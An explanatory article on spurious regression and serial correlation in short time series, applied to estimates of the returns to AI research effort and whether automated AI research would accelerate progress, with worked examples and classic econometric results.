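# Spurious regression and serial correlation in short series on AI research and algorithmic progress

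## What is being estimated, and the statistical terms needed

Spurious regression is a strong and apparently significant statistical relation between two unrelated series, which arises because both rise or wander over time. Serial correlation means that each error tends to resemble the ones just before it, and it usually makes a small data set look more informative than it is. Econometricians have long known about both problems, which occur together, in acute form, in recent work that tries to measure how much algorithmic progress AI research effort produces. This work compares a measure of effort with a measure of progress. Both measures have climbed steadily for a decade or less, often with one observation a year, and two such series correlate almost perfectly whether or not one affects the other.

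The size of the returns to research matters because, in simple models, it determines whether progress would speed up on its own or peter out if AI systems came to do the research that improves AI systems.

### Research input, algorithmic efficiency and r

*Research input*, written I, is a measure of the effort put into research. Analysts have used the number of researchers, papers or authors of papers, spending, and experimental compute (the computing power used to try out ideas). These are all proxies for effort, and the choice between them matters. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that a narrow count of people in a new field can grow far faster than a broad one simply because it starts from a lower base.

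*Algorithmic efficiency*, written A, is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method reaches last year's score with half the compute, A has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, A rose 700-fold, or about nine and a half doublings. A can't be measured directly, so analysts estimate it. They either fix a benchmark and a score and track the resources that successive systems need to reach it, or fit a model that separates the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger computers.

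The *returns to research effort*, r, are the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of research input yields in the long run. For example, if a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 4,000 in four years while the compute needed for a given result falls to a sixteenth, input has doubled twice and efficiency four times. If the extra researchers caused the efficiency gain, and the field has settled into steady growth, r is 2.

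### The Jones law

Behind r stands an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy, and that later authors applied to single technologies:

(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the growth rate responds to research input at a given moment. With λ = 1, doubling the input doubles the growth rate. With λ = 0.5, it multiplies the growth rate by 1.41, because researchers duplicate one another's work or cannot divide it up. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. With β = 0.5 and constant input, every doubling of efficiency, A, cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. With β = 0, the level of efficiency does not affect the growth rate. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace, and its value depends on the units of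 measurement. The returns to research effort are the ratio of the exponents, r = λ/β.

Estimating two exponents from a few observations is hard, and there is a shortcut. Call the growth rates of efficiency and input g_A and g_I, and suppose that both are constant, a state known as *balanced growth*. Take logarithms of the law, then differentiate with respect to time:

ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

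0 = −β g_A + λ g_I, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

The zero appears because a constant growth rate does not change. Two average growth rates are then enough to calculate r, which is why the method is popular. For example, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which puts r at about one.

This result assumes balanced growth. Outside balanced growth, the zero is replaced by the rate at which ln g_A changes, so efficiency growth slows when it is above r · g_I and speeds up when it is below. The speed of this adjustment depends on β. If efficiency doubles every year in balanced growth, a small departure halves in about a year when β is 1 and in about ten years when β is 0.1, which is as long as most of the series in question. Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio of average growth rates is still close to r outside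 balanced growth if input rises steadily and λ is large. The ratio can be misleading when λ is small.

Under balanced growth, we also cannot estimate λ and β separately. For example, λ = 1 with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.2 with β = 0.1 both give r = 2, and both pairs fit two perfectly straight lines on a log scale equally well.

### Why one is the threshold

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI's companion to the 2024 survey, models a case in which AI systems do all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed. Research effort is then the compute stock c times the efficiency A with which it runs automated researchers, or I = c · A. Substituting this into the Jones law gives a growth rate of θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above one, each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate and progress accelerates by itself. If r is exactly one,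 the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below one, it falls as efficiency improves.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates the same logic by counting research papers. One automated researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same hardware runs two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. If the number of papers required instead grows by only half each time, the second doubling takes three papers and a month and a half, and each later doubling is faster than the last. Progress holds a steady pace when the number of papers required exactly doubles each time.

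Eth and Davidson define r by doublings of *cumulative* research, meaning all the research done so far, whereas the Jones law uses current research effort. The two definitions agree once effort has grown at a steady rate for long enough, because cumulative research then grows at the same rate. They can differ over a short series, especially if the count of past research begins only where the data begin.

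The threshold of one applies to this simplest model, in which thinking is the only input. Real AI research also needs compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, let research effort depend on both labour and experimental compute, and write ε_K for the percentage by which effort rises when compute alone rises by one per cent. If labour can partly substitute for compute, the condition for self-acceleration with a fixed compute stock becomes (1 − ε_K) · λ/β > 1. Their central guess for ε_K is two thirds, which means r = λ/β must exceed three. If labour cannot substitute for compute at all, effort is eventually limited by the compute available for experiments, and no value of r is high enough. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, and that researchers can learn much from small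 experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed, since nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

Most published estimates of r for AI concern the efficiency of *training* a model, while the number of automated researchers that a computer can run depends on the efficiency of *running* one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore relies mainly on running costs. It also includes a condition on how fast AI takes over research tasks that only humans could do before, so in its model an r above one is necessary but not sufficient.

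In little more than two years, estimates of r went from a survey of methods to policy arguments. Erdil and colleagues supplied the estimation methods in 2024. Eth and Davidson applied the approach to the prospect of automated AI research in 2025, as did Ho and Whitfill. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made r one of three factors in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. That same month, Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, used estimates of r to argue that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion. In October, Tadepalli compared published values, whose central estimates range from about 0.8 to 4. The threshold is within that range, so errors that would otherwise be harmless can reverse the conclusion.

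### The statistical terms

A *log scale* shows equal ratios as equal distances. In logarithms to base two, efficiencies of 1, 2, 4 and 8 become 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each increase of 1 is a doubling, and steady exponential growth plots as a straight line. This literature mostly uses natural logarithms for growth rates, so tripling every year is a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. The base cancels in the ratio g_A/g_I.

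The *trend* of a series is the part of its movement that depends only on the date. In the field described above, where the number of researchers quadruples in four years, log efficiency has a trend of one doubling a year and log input has a trend of half a doubling a year.

A regression fits the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the observations. Each gap is a *residual*. If the fitted line gives 5.0 doublings of efficiency for 2020 and the measured value is 5.3, the residual is 0.3. We use residuals to estimate the errors, which are the observations' unobservable departures from the true line.

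The *standard error* of an estimate is its estimated standard deviation across repeated samples. When a line with a slope and an intercept is fitted to ten observations, the interval within 2.31 standard errors of the estimated slope should contain the true slope in 95% of samples. If the estimated slope is 1.2 and its standard error is 0.2, that interval runs from 0.74 to 1.66. The 95% figure holds only if the errors are independent of one another, equally variable and roughly normally distributed.

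The *t statistic* is the distance between an estimate and a hypothetical value, measured in standard errors. The slope of 1.2 has a t statistic of 6 against zero, which is very strong evidence that the slope isn't zero, but only 1 against one, which is almost no evidence that it differs from one. Software reports the comparison with zero by default, but the debate about self-acceleration depends on the comparison with one.

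*R²* is the share of the variation in the explained series that the fitted line accounts for. For ten yearly values that rise from 0 to 9 doublings, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 82.5. If the squared residuals add up to 2, *R²* is 1 − 2/82.5, or 0.98.

*Serial correlation*, also called autocorrelation, is correlation between an error and the errors of earlier periods. For example, a new architecture might lift efficiency 0.4 doublings above the line in 2017, 0.3 in 2018 and 0.2 in 2019, so that all three errors have the same cause.

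The last two terms describe what a series does after such a shock, and a coin will serve for both. In a *random walk with drift*, each value is the previous value plus a constant step plus a random shock. Let log efficiency rise every year by one doubling, plus half a doubling for heads or minus half for tails. The shocks pile up: after ten years the expected gain is ten doublings, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Erdil and colleagues describe the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish in a similar way, as drift with random fluctuation on top, and with a jump in 2020 when its developers brought in neural networks. A *trend-stationary* series returns to a fixed line instead. Toss the same coin every year, but add or subtract the half doubling from the line itself, and after ten years efficiency is still exactly half a doubling from where the line puts it. (Two random walks can also be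 tied to each other, so that some combination of them keeps returning to a stable value; econometricians call this cointegration.)

### The size of the ratio and the cause of the progress

To estimate r, we need to know how large the ratio of growth rates is and whether research input caused the progress. The formula r = g_A/g_I makes it easy to answer only the first question.

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold, for all AI software. With research input tripling every year, the ratio of the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency to that of research input ranges from 0.4 to 2.1. Better measurement would narrow this range, but it would not show whether the growth in research input causes the growth in efficiency.

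Setting λ to zero in the Jones law gives the *no-input model*, in which measured research input has no effect on progress. If β is also zero, efficiency grows at the constant rate θ whatever the researchers do. In the field whose headcount doubled twice while efficiency doubled four times, the ratio of growth rates would still be 2, as it would if headcount were replaced by any other series that doubled every two years. Erdil and colleagues therefore treat rejecting λ = 0 as a basic requirement for any input measure used to support predictions, and report that measures often fail it.

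Another possible cause is compute, which grew alongside both series. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains credited to research may have come from, or depended on, larger computers, which would push estimates of r upward. Dividing one growth rate by another cannot reveal this mistake, because it involves no regression and so leaves no residuals to inspect. Researchers often have little more than growth rates to work with. Ho and Whitfill, for example, had only an average growth rate for software progress and had to assume that the rate was constant.

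Predicting what a hundred times as many automated researchers would achieve requires the causal answer. Under the no-input model, they would achieve nothing, no matter how precise the measured ratio was.

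## Count how many independent observations the series contain

To reject the no-input model, we need dates on which research input and efficiency both departed from their trends. A data file with many rows may contain few such dates. An *independent time point* is a date with a new measurement whose error does not carry over from neighbouring dates. Series on AI progress usually have far more rows than independent time points because of how people build them.

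Suppose that each year's error keeps half of the previous year's error and adds a new shock. The average of ten such errors has 2.6 times the variance of an average of ten independent errors of the same size. It is therefore about as precise as an average of four independent errors, but standard software calculates its precision as if all ten were independent.

The output side starts from test results, and the input side from counts. Ho and Whitfill, for example, took the number of papers published each year under the natural language processing and deep learning headings in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. Erdil and colleagues recount that when the input is spending, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors divide it by researchers' wages to get something closer to a number of researchers. The analyst then puts input and output on a shared calendar, which can add rows without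 adding information. Ten yearly headcounts become 120 monthly rows if every month receives its year's value.

### One growth rate turned into a yearly series

Erdil and colleagues had a single doubling time for each of four fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true) and linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints). In vision, efficiency doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Anyone who wants a yearly series has to calculate it from that number, which gives 0 doublings in 2012, 1.33 in 2013 and so on to 13.33 in 2022, so all eleven rows come from one measured quantity.

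The series is a straight line by construction. It rises by 1.33 every year, regardless of how many people the field hired the year before, so its yearly changes have no variation for research input to explain.

If we regress this line on log research input, the shape of the residuals comes from the input series alone. Suppose hiring ran ahead of its trend from 2014 to 2017 and then fell behind. The fitted values are then too high in the first period and too low in the second, so the residuals are negative for several years and then positive for several years. This serial correlation appears even though nobody observed any yearly change in efficiency.

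An error in the doubling time is harder to see. If the true figure was twelve months, the series is 0.33 doublings too high in 2013, 0.67 in 2014 and 3.33 in 2022. These errors also lie on a straight line. If log input is nearly straight too, the regression absorbs nearly all of the errors into its slope, so the residuals don't reveal them.

For language models, Ho and Whitfill also use a single average growth rate for efficiency. In one of their estimates, the inputs are average growth rates too, taken from OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers between 2022 and 2025. This gives only one observation for testing whether efficiency grows faster when inputs do.

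### Hundreds of models from one decade

A larger data set seems to solve this. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Simplified, their method fits

L = f(C · e^(g·t))

where L is a model's prediction error, C the compute used to train it, t its date and g the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. The models differ in size as well as date, and this is what lets the analyst separate g from the effect of bigger computers. But time enters only as the linear term g·t. If progress stalled in 2016 and leapt in 2018, the stall and the leap end up in the scatter around the curve. A yearly efficiency series computed from g is again a straight line, with 200 models behind it instead of a handful.

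The analyst could estimate a separate level for each year instead of one common rate. That would yield about a dozen yearly estimates, the maximum for such data no matter how many models they include.

Models from the same year share much of their error because their developers read the same papers, copy the same architecture and train on similar text. In an invented example with twenty models a year for ten years, each model's error has a part common to its year, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and a part of its own, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The usual formula treats all 200 errors as independent and gives the yearly trend a standard error of 0.028 doublings, but the correct value is 0.060. With 200 models a year, the usual formula gives 0.009 and the correct value is 0.056. Ten times as much data therefore makes the estimate only about 8 per cent more precise,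 while the reported precision more than triples. Data like these, sorted by date, show strong serial correlation because neighbouring rows mostly share a year. Errors are also correlated between years when developers keep the previous year's architecture and data.

More recent estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It also warns that the estimates rest on limited observational data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year, as a single ratio between two dates. They also list efficiency growth inside the AI companies,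 which have most of the compute, among the biggest unknowns.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined records from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI into what they describe as the largest dataset of current and past prices for running benchmarks. They wanted to correct for the fact that much of the progress on benchmarks came from more expensive models. These prices are closer to the running efficiency that matters for automated researchers. But adding models and benchmarks to the dataset increases the number of rows much faster than the number of years covered.

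### Inputs with filled gaps

Counts of researchers often exist only for some years, and analysts fill in the rest. Every method of filling in the missing years makes the errors in neighbouring years correlated, even if the original counts are correct.

*Interpolation* draws a line between known values. Suppose surveys give a field's headcount in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and the analyst connects them on a log scale. The file then has nine yearly rows but only three measurements. If the 2020 survey is too high by 0.4 doublings, the error is 0.1 in 2017, 0.2 in 2018, 0.3 in 2019 and 0.4 in 2020, and then shrinks at the same pace. Even if the three survey errors are independent and have the same variance, the errors for 2019 and 2020 have a correlation of 0.95.

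Smoothing has a milder version of the same effect. In a three-year moving average of independent errors, adjacent values have a correlation of two thirds because they share two of their three terms, and values two years apart have a correlation of one third. An analyst who smooths a noisy count to make the chart readable and then runs a regression on the smoothed values has created this correlation.

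*Carrying forward* means repeating the last known value until a new one arrives. If the true headcount grows by half a doubling a year and there is no new survey for three years, the series is too low by 0.5 doublings in the first year, 1.0 in the second and 1.5 in the third. A survey in the fourth year removes the whole error at once, so the series shows three years of no growth and then a jump of two doublings, instead of steady growth.

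Past values persist longest in a running total. When the input is cumulative research, as in Eth and Davidson's definition of r, each value includes all earlier research, so overcounting one year inflates every later total. The total also looks very smooth, which makes it tempting to use but leaves little variation to compare with changes in efficiency.

### Records that can only rise

Many output series keep only the best result so far. On each date the record is either the previous record or a new result that beats it:

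record today = max(record yesterday, best new result)

So an error that makes one result look too good stays in the series until a later result exceeds it.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, shows how long that can take. GPT-4 set the record in March 2023 with an estimated 126.2 points, and no model exceeded it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 at the end of February 2024. In a monthly series, GPT-4's score would fill eleven rows. Its 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so if the estimate is three points too high, all eleven rows are too. A better model whose score was estimated slightly too low would not have changed the record.

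Luck also pushes records upward. If ten equally good models compete and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's score is on average 1.5 standard deviations above its true value. With fifty models, the average is 2.2. Developers release more models each year than they used to, so this bias tends to grow, which looks like progress.

Epoch AI marks 23 models up to June 2026 as record-setting, out of well over a hundred releases. Ten of the 23 answer directly, and thirteen are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Merging the two groups into one record leaves 18, because the later direct-answer models were behind the best reasoning models when they came out. Even 18 overstates the number of independent observations, because OpenAI made ten of the thirteen record-setting reasoning models, and some of them, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro,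 are variants of one system. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread opened in 2024, that "the frontier" followed OpenAI's path for a while and Anthropic's later, so changes in its slope partly reflect which company was ahead.

In some series, the results build on one another. Participants in the nanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible on eight graphics processors of a set type. According to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from nanogpt*, they set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Because training time is timed directly, the series comes unusually close to measuring algorithmic efficiency itself. But each entry keeps most of the improvements before it, so its time largely reflects the sum of earlier steps. The independent information is in the 76 steps between records, which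 cover less than two years. Failed attempts are not included, so the series cannot show how much effort each step took.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer the progress of the leading companies from released models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The measure, log-perplexity or loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76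 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token.

The release covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on one fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight segments that meet in February 2026, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast.

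The fit estimates four parameters (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) from at most 13 points. The earlier slope depends heavily on one of these points. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by 0.07 to 0.09 from 2022 to early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Loss therefore dropped once and then stayed nearly flat in those years, rather than declining slowly and steadily. The steep segment covers less than a year. Both problems make the ratio of seven between the slopes uncertain, and the Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits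 the trend. Even at the low end of that range, loss clearly fell faster in 2026.

The 13 errors may not be independent either. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and thezvi reports a concern that the published values do not correct for this. A tokenizer that cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens makes each token harder to predict, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, every model from GPT-4o onward would share one upward error, and some of the flat stretch would be an artefact of the tokenizer change. The held-out text is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and any peculiarity in it affects all the points.

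The record lacks the training compute behind each model and a matching series of research input, both of which are needed to estimate r. OpenAI did not publish the compute, though Raschka would have liked the same chart with it on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs, so the fall in the series measures their combined effect and not A. On research input, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that two years of research may have reached a finished model at the same time, in which case the input of 2026 would be the wrong one to compare.

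Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. He published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and cautions that the two companies used different test data. Epoch AI's index and METR's own capability index show no matching break. The second company's curve adds data points but hardly any new dates, because it covers the same years.

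### Rows and time points compared

The table gives the largest number of time points that the construction of each series allows. Where only a growth rate exists, an analyst can generate any number of rows from it, and the table uses one per year.

| Series | Span | Rows | Time points with independent information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision efficiency (Erdil and colleagues) | 2012–2022 | 11 | None; one growth rate |
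| Language-model efficiency and OpenAI's inputs (Ho and Whitfill) | 2022–2025 | 4 | None; one growth rate each |
| Compute needed to match GPT-2 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2019–2026 | 8 | 2, giving one change |
| Language-model evaluations (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | Over 200 | About 12 with a level for each year; none with one common rate |
| Headcount from three surveys (invented) | 2016–2024 | 9 | 3 |
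| Capabilities Index records, merged (Epoch AI) | 2023–2026 | 18 | Fewer than 18 |
| nanoGPT speedrun (4o4-ai) | 2024–2026 | 77 | At most 76 steps, over 22 months |
| OpenAI pretraining loss (Pachocki) | 2022–2026 | 13 | At most 13 |
| Stockfish efficiency (Erdil and colleagues) | 2013–2024 | One per version tested | The changes between versions |

Stockfish has the richest output series here, because its developers update the program often and anyone can rerun the old versions. But a regression needs input and output for the same dates, so the series with fewer observations limits the sample size. If the only measure of effort on Stockfish is a yearly count of contributors, hundreds of dated versions yield only about a dozen usable pairs.

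## Regress efficiency on research input in levels, and see why a close fit proves little

With a dozen usable pairs at most, the obvious next step is to plot log efficiency against log research input and fit a line. This *levels regression* leaves the trends in both series. The line nearly always fits closely, whether or not research contributed to efficiency.

### An invented ten-year example

The *worked example* uses two invented series for one field over ten years, both measured in doublings since the first year. Research input x grows 42-fold and efficiency y grows 512-fold.

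| Year | Input x | Efficiency y | Change in x | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Input rises by 0.6 doublings a year on average and efficiency by 1.0. The correlation between the two columns of yearly changes is exactly zero. Input grew fastest in year 3, when efficiency gained less than usual, and efficiency made its largest gain in year 5, when input grew at its average pace. Nothing here suggests that efficiency grows faster in the years when input does, though research might still act with a delay.

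Fitting the line y = a + b·x to the levels of the ten invented observations gives a slope b of 1.69. This is the sum of the products of the two series' deviations from their means, 51.08, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of input, 30.20. R² is 0.98, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.086, so the t statistic against zero is about 20 and the 95% interval runs from 1.49 to 1.89. The t statistic against one, the threshold for self-acceleration, is 8, so the regression, taken at face value, would settle the debate about an intelligence explosion.

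This result depends little on what happened in any given year. If we reverse the order of the nine yearly changes in input, so that year 9's hiring happens in year 1, year 8's in year 2 and so on, and leave efficiency unchanged, the slope is again 1.69, with an R² of 0.97 and a t statistic of 17. The reordered history of research effort gives the same answer because it also starts at 0 and rises to 5.4.

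### Yule's nonsense correlations

Statisticians have known about such results for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the Church of England's share of all marriages with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. If the true correlation were zero, this value would be more than six standard errors from it by the ordinary formula for 46 observations, and the odds against it would be many millions to one.

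Yule imagined an enthusiast who attributes both declines to the spread of scientific thinking. Yule himself thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear if the two series ran for long enough. If so, the ordinary formula is very badly wrong. He traced the error to the assumption that each year's value is unrelated to the previous year's, and he coined the term "serial correlation" for such a relation.

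To show what can go wrong, he took two sine waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a whole cycle is zero. But over a short stretch each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 if both are rising or both falling, and close to −1 if one is rising and the other falling. An observer who sees only a tenth of the cycle will therefore nearly always find a correlation near +1 or −1, the values furthest from the true value of zero.

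Yule then ran experiments with samples of ten observations, the length of most series on AI research. He used three kinds of series. The first consisted of independent random numbers, and the second of running totals of such numbers, which are random walks. The third was in effect a running total of running totals, so its growth rate wandered too, and fast growth in one year usually continued into the next. For each kind, he calculated 600 correlations between pairs of unrelated samples. With ten independent observations, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 in size to be significant at the 5% level.

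| Kind of series, ten observations | Above 0.6 in size | Above 0.8 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 32% | 12% | 3% |
| Series with a wandering growth rate | 78% | 58% | 37% |

The samples in the last row usually trend up or down over their whole length. In 54 of the 60 that Yule examined, the first and last values lay on opposite sides of the sample's mean. Two series with such trends correlate strongly, whatever caused the trends. Yule drew a milder conclusion about random walks. He found that their correlations vary much more than the formula predicts, with a standard deviation of 0.51 instead of about 0.32, but do not tend towards −1 or +1.

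Data on research effort probably resemble the last row more than the middle one, since a field that hires heavily one year tends to do so the next. In the worked example, the correlation between one year's change in input and the next year's is about 0.5, though nine changes give only a rough estimate. AI data are also worse than Yule's in that research input and efficiency have both risen, so nonsense correlations between them are positive. Yule's series had no preferred direction, so about half of their nonsense correlations were negative and would have puzzled anyone who expected a positive effect.

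### Why a longer sample does not help

Half a century later, economists were still publishing regressions of this kind. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) complained of equations with an R² of 0.997 and obvious serial correlation in the residuals. They generated two independent random walks of 50 observations each, regressed one on the other, and repeated this 100 times. The usual t test at the 5% level should have been significant in about five of the 100 runs, but it was significant in about three quarters of them. The t statistic averaged 4.5 in absolute value, compared with the 0.8 expected for independent observations. They estimated that a slope would need a t of 11.2, instead of 2.0, to be significant.

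Adding explanatory variables made spurious results more common. The test found a relation in 76% of runs with one irrelevant random walk as the explanatory variable, and in 96% with five. When Granger and Newbold regressed the *changes* in the random walks on each other, the rate fell to between 2% and 10%, roughly what it should be with so few runs.

They also gave an example from real data, a study that had regressed British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on autonomous expenditure and the money stock. R², adjusted for the number of variables, was 0.99 in levels but −0.03 in changes, meaning that the two variables explained none of the variation in consumption changes. The study had sixteen yearly observations, about as many as AI researchers have, and the contrast between levels and changes is as stark as in the worked example.

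Granger and Newbold had found this by simulation. The explanation came from the econometrician Peter Phillips (1986), in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, who proved that for independent random walks the t statistic has no limiting distribution and grows without bound as the sample gets longer. The reason is visible in an identity that holds for any regression with one explanatory variable. If R is the correlation and T the number of observations, then

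t = R · √(T − 2) / √(1 − R²)

With independent observations, R shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√T, which offsets the factor √(T − 2), so t keeps the same distribution at every sample size. With random walks, R does not shrink, so t tends to grow with the sample size. A correlation of 0.5 has a t statistic of 1.6 with ten observations, 4.0 with fifty and 12.9 with five hundred.

R doesn't shrink as the sample grows because a random walk looks the same at every scale. Over a sample four times as long, its swings are typically twice as high and last four times as long, so the sample still contains only a few of them. Two unrelated walks with a few large swings each will often swing together by chance. R² therefore doesn't settle on zero or any other value, however long the sample, but its average can be calculated. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation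 of two AR(1) processes* (2023) recounts that Ernst, Shepp and Wyner found a variance of 0.2405 for the correlation between two independent random walks. Since the correlation has a mean of zero, this is also the average R² in long samples. Granger and Newbold's simulations had given 0.26.

For this reason, Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, proposes distinguishing the empirical correlation from the population correlation. Two independent random walks have a population correlation of zero on every date. Their empirical correlation measures whether the two particular paths moved together over time, and for series like these it does not estimate the population correlation.

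By the same identity, interpolating the worked example's ten years into 120 monthly rows would raise the t statistic from 20 to about 76 if R² stayed at 0.98.

Rank correlations can also be large for unrelated random walks, even though they use only the order of the values and so cannot be dominated by a few extreme values at the end of a walk. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) proves that the two most common ones, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, do not settle at zero as the walks get longer. In its simulations with 2,000 observations, the ordinary correlation exceeded 0.5 in size for 40% of unrelated pairs, and Spearman's rho did so for 37%. Kendall's tau did so for only 14%, but its values are smaller to begin with, and standard tests based on either rank correlation gave a false positive about 94% of the time. When both series rise every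 year, as in the worked example, both rank correlations are exactly one whether or not the series are related.

### Series with a trend

Granger, Newbold and Phillips studied random walks without drift, which have no average direction. Log efficiency and log research input clearly drift, which changes what the levels regression converges to and connects it to the ratio of their growth rates.

Suppose that both series are random walks with drift and have nothing to do with each other. Input gains d_x doublings a year on average and efficiency d_y. After t years,

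x = d_x · t + accumulated shocks

y = d_y · t + accumulated shocks

The drift terms grow in proportion to t, but the accumulated shocks typically grow only in proportion to √t. As the sample lengthens, the drift terms dominate the sums from which we calculate the slope:

b ≈ (d_x · d_y · Σt²) / (d_x² · Σt²) = d_y / d_x

with t measured from its mean if the regression has an intercept. This is the derivation that Whelan (2011), in *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration*, gives for two completely unrelated series. The slope tends to the ratio of the drifts. In the worked example that ratio is 1.0/0.6, or 1.67, and the regression gave 1.69.

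Ten years are enough for the drift to dominate here. The yearly changes in input have a standard deviation of 0.19 doublings. If they were independent, the sum of nine of them would have a standard deviation of 0.58 doublings, about a tenth of the drift of 5.4. For efficiency the figures are 0.85 and 9.0, again a ratio of about a tenth.

The ratio of the drifts is also g_A/g_I, the shortcut estimate of r under balanced growth. Erdil and colleagues call that ratio the "naive" method, good for rough estimates, and list linear regression as a separate method that is better if there are enough data. For two series that climb steadily for ten years, a regression in levels is nearly the same method. The growth-rate ratio can be calculated from the first and last years alone, as 9.0/5.4, and including the eight years in between changes the slope by only 0.02. The regression also gives a standard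 error and an R², but both are misleading.

When the series have drift, R² and the t statistic become more misleading as the sample grows. Ventosa-Santaulària (2009), in *Spurious Regression*, reviews Entorf's 1997 result that for independent random walks with drift, R² tends to one and the t statistic grows in proportion to T. The t statistic grows this fast because, with drift, the unexplained share in the identity above, 1 − R², shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so dividing by its square root contributes a second factor of √T.

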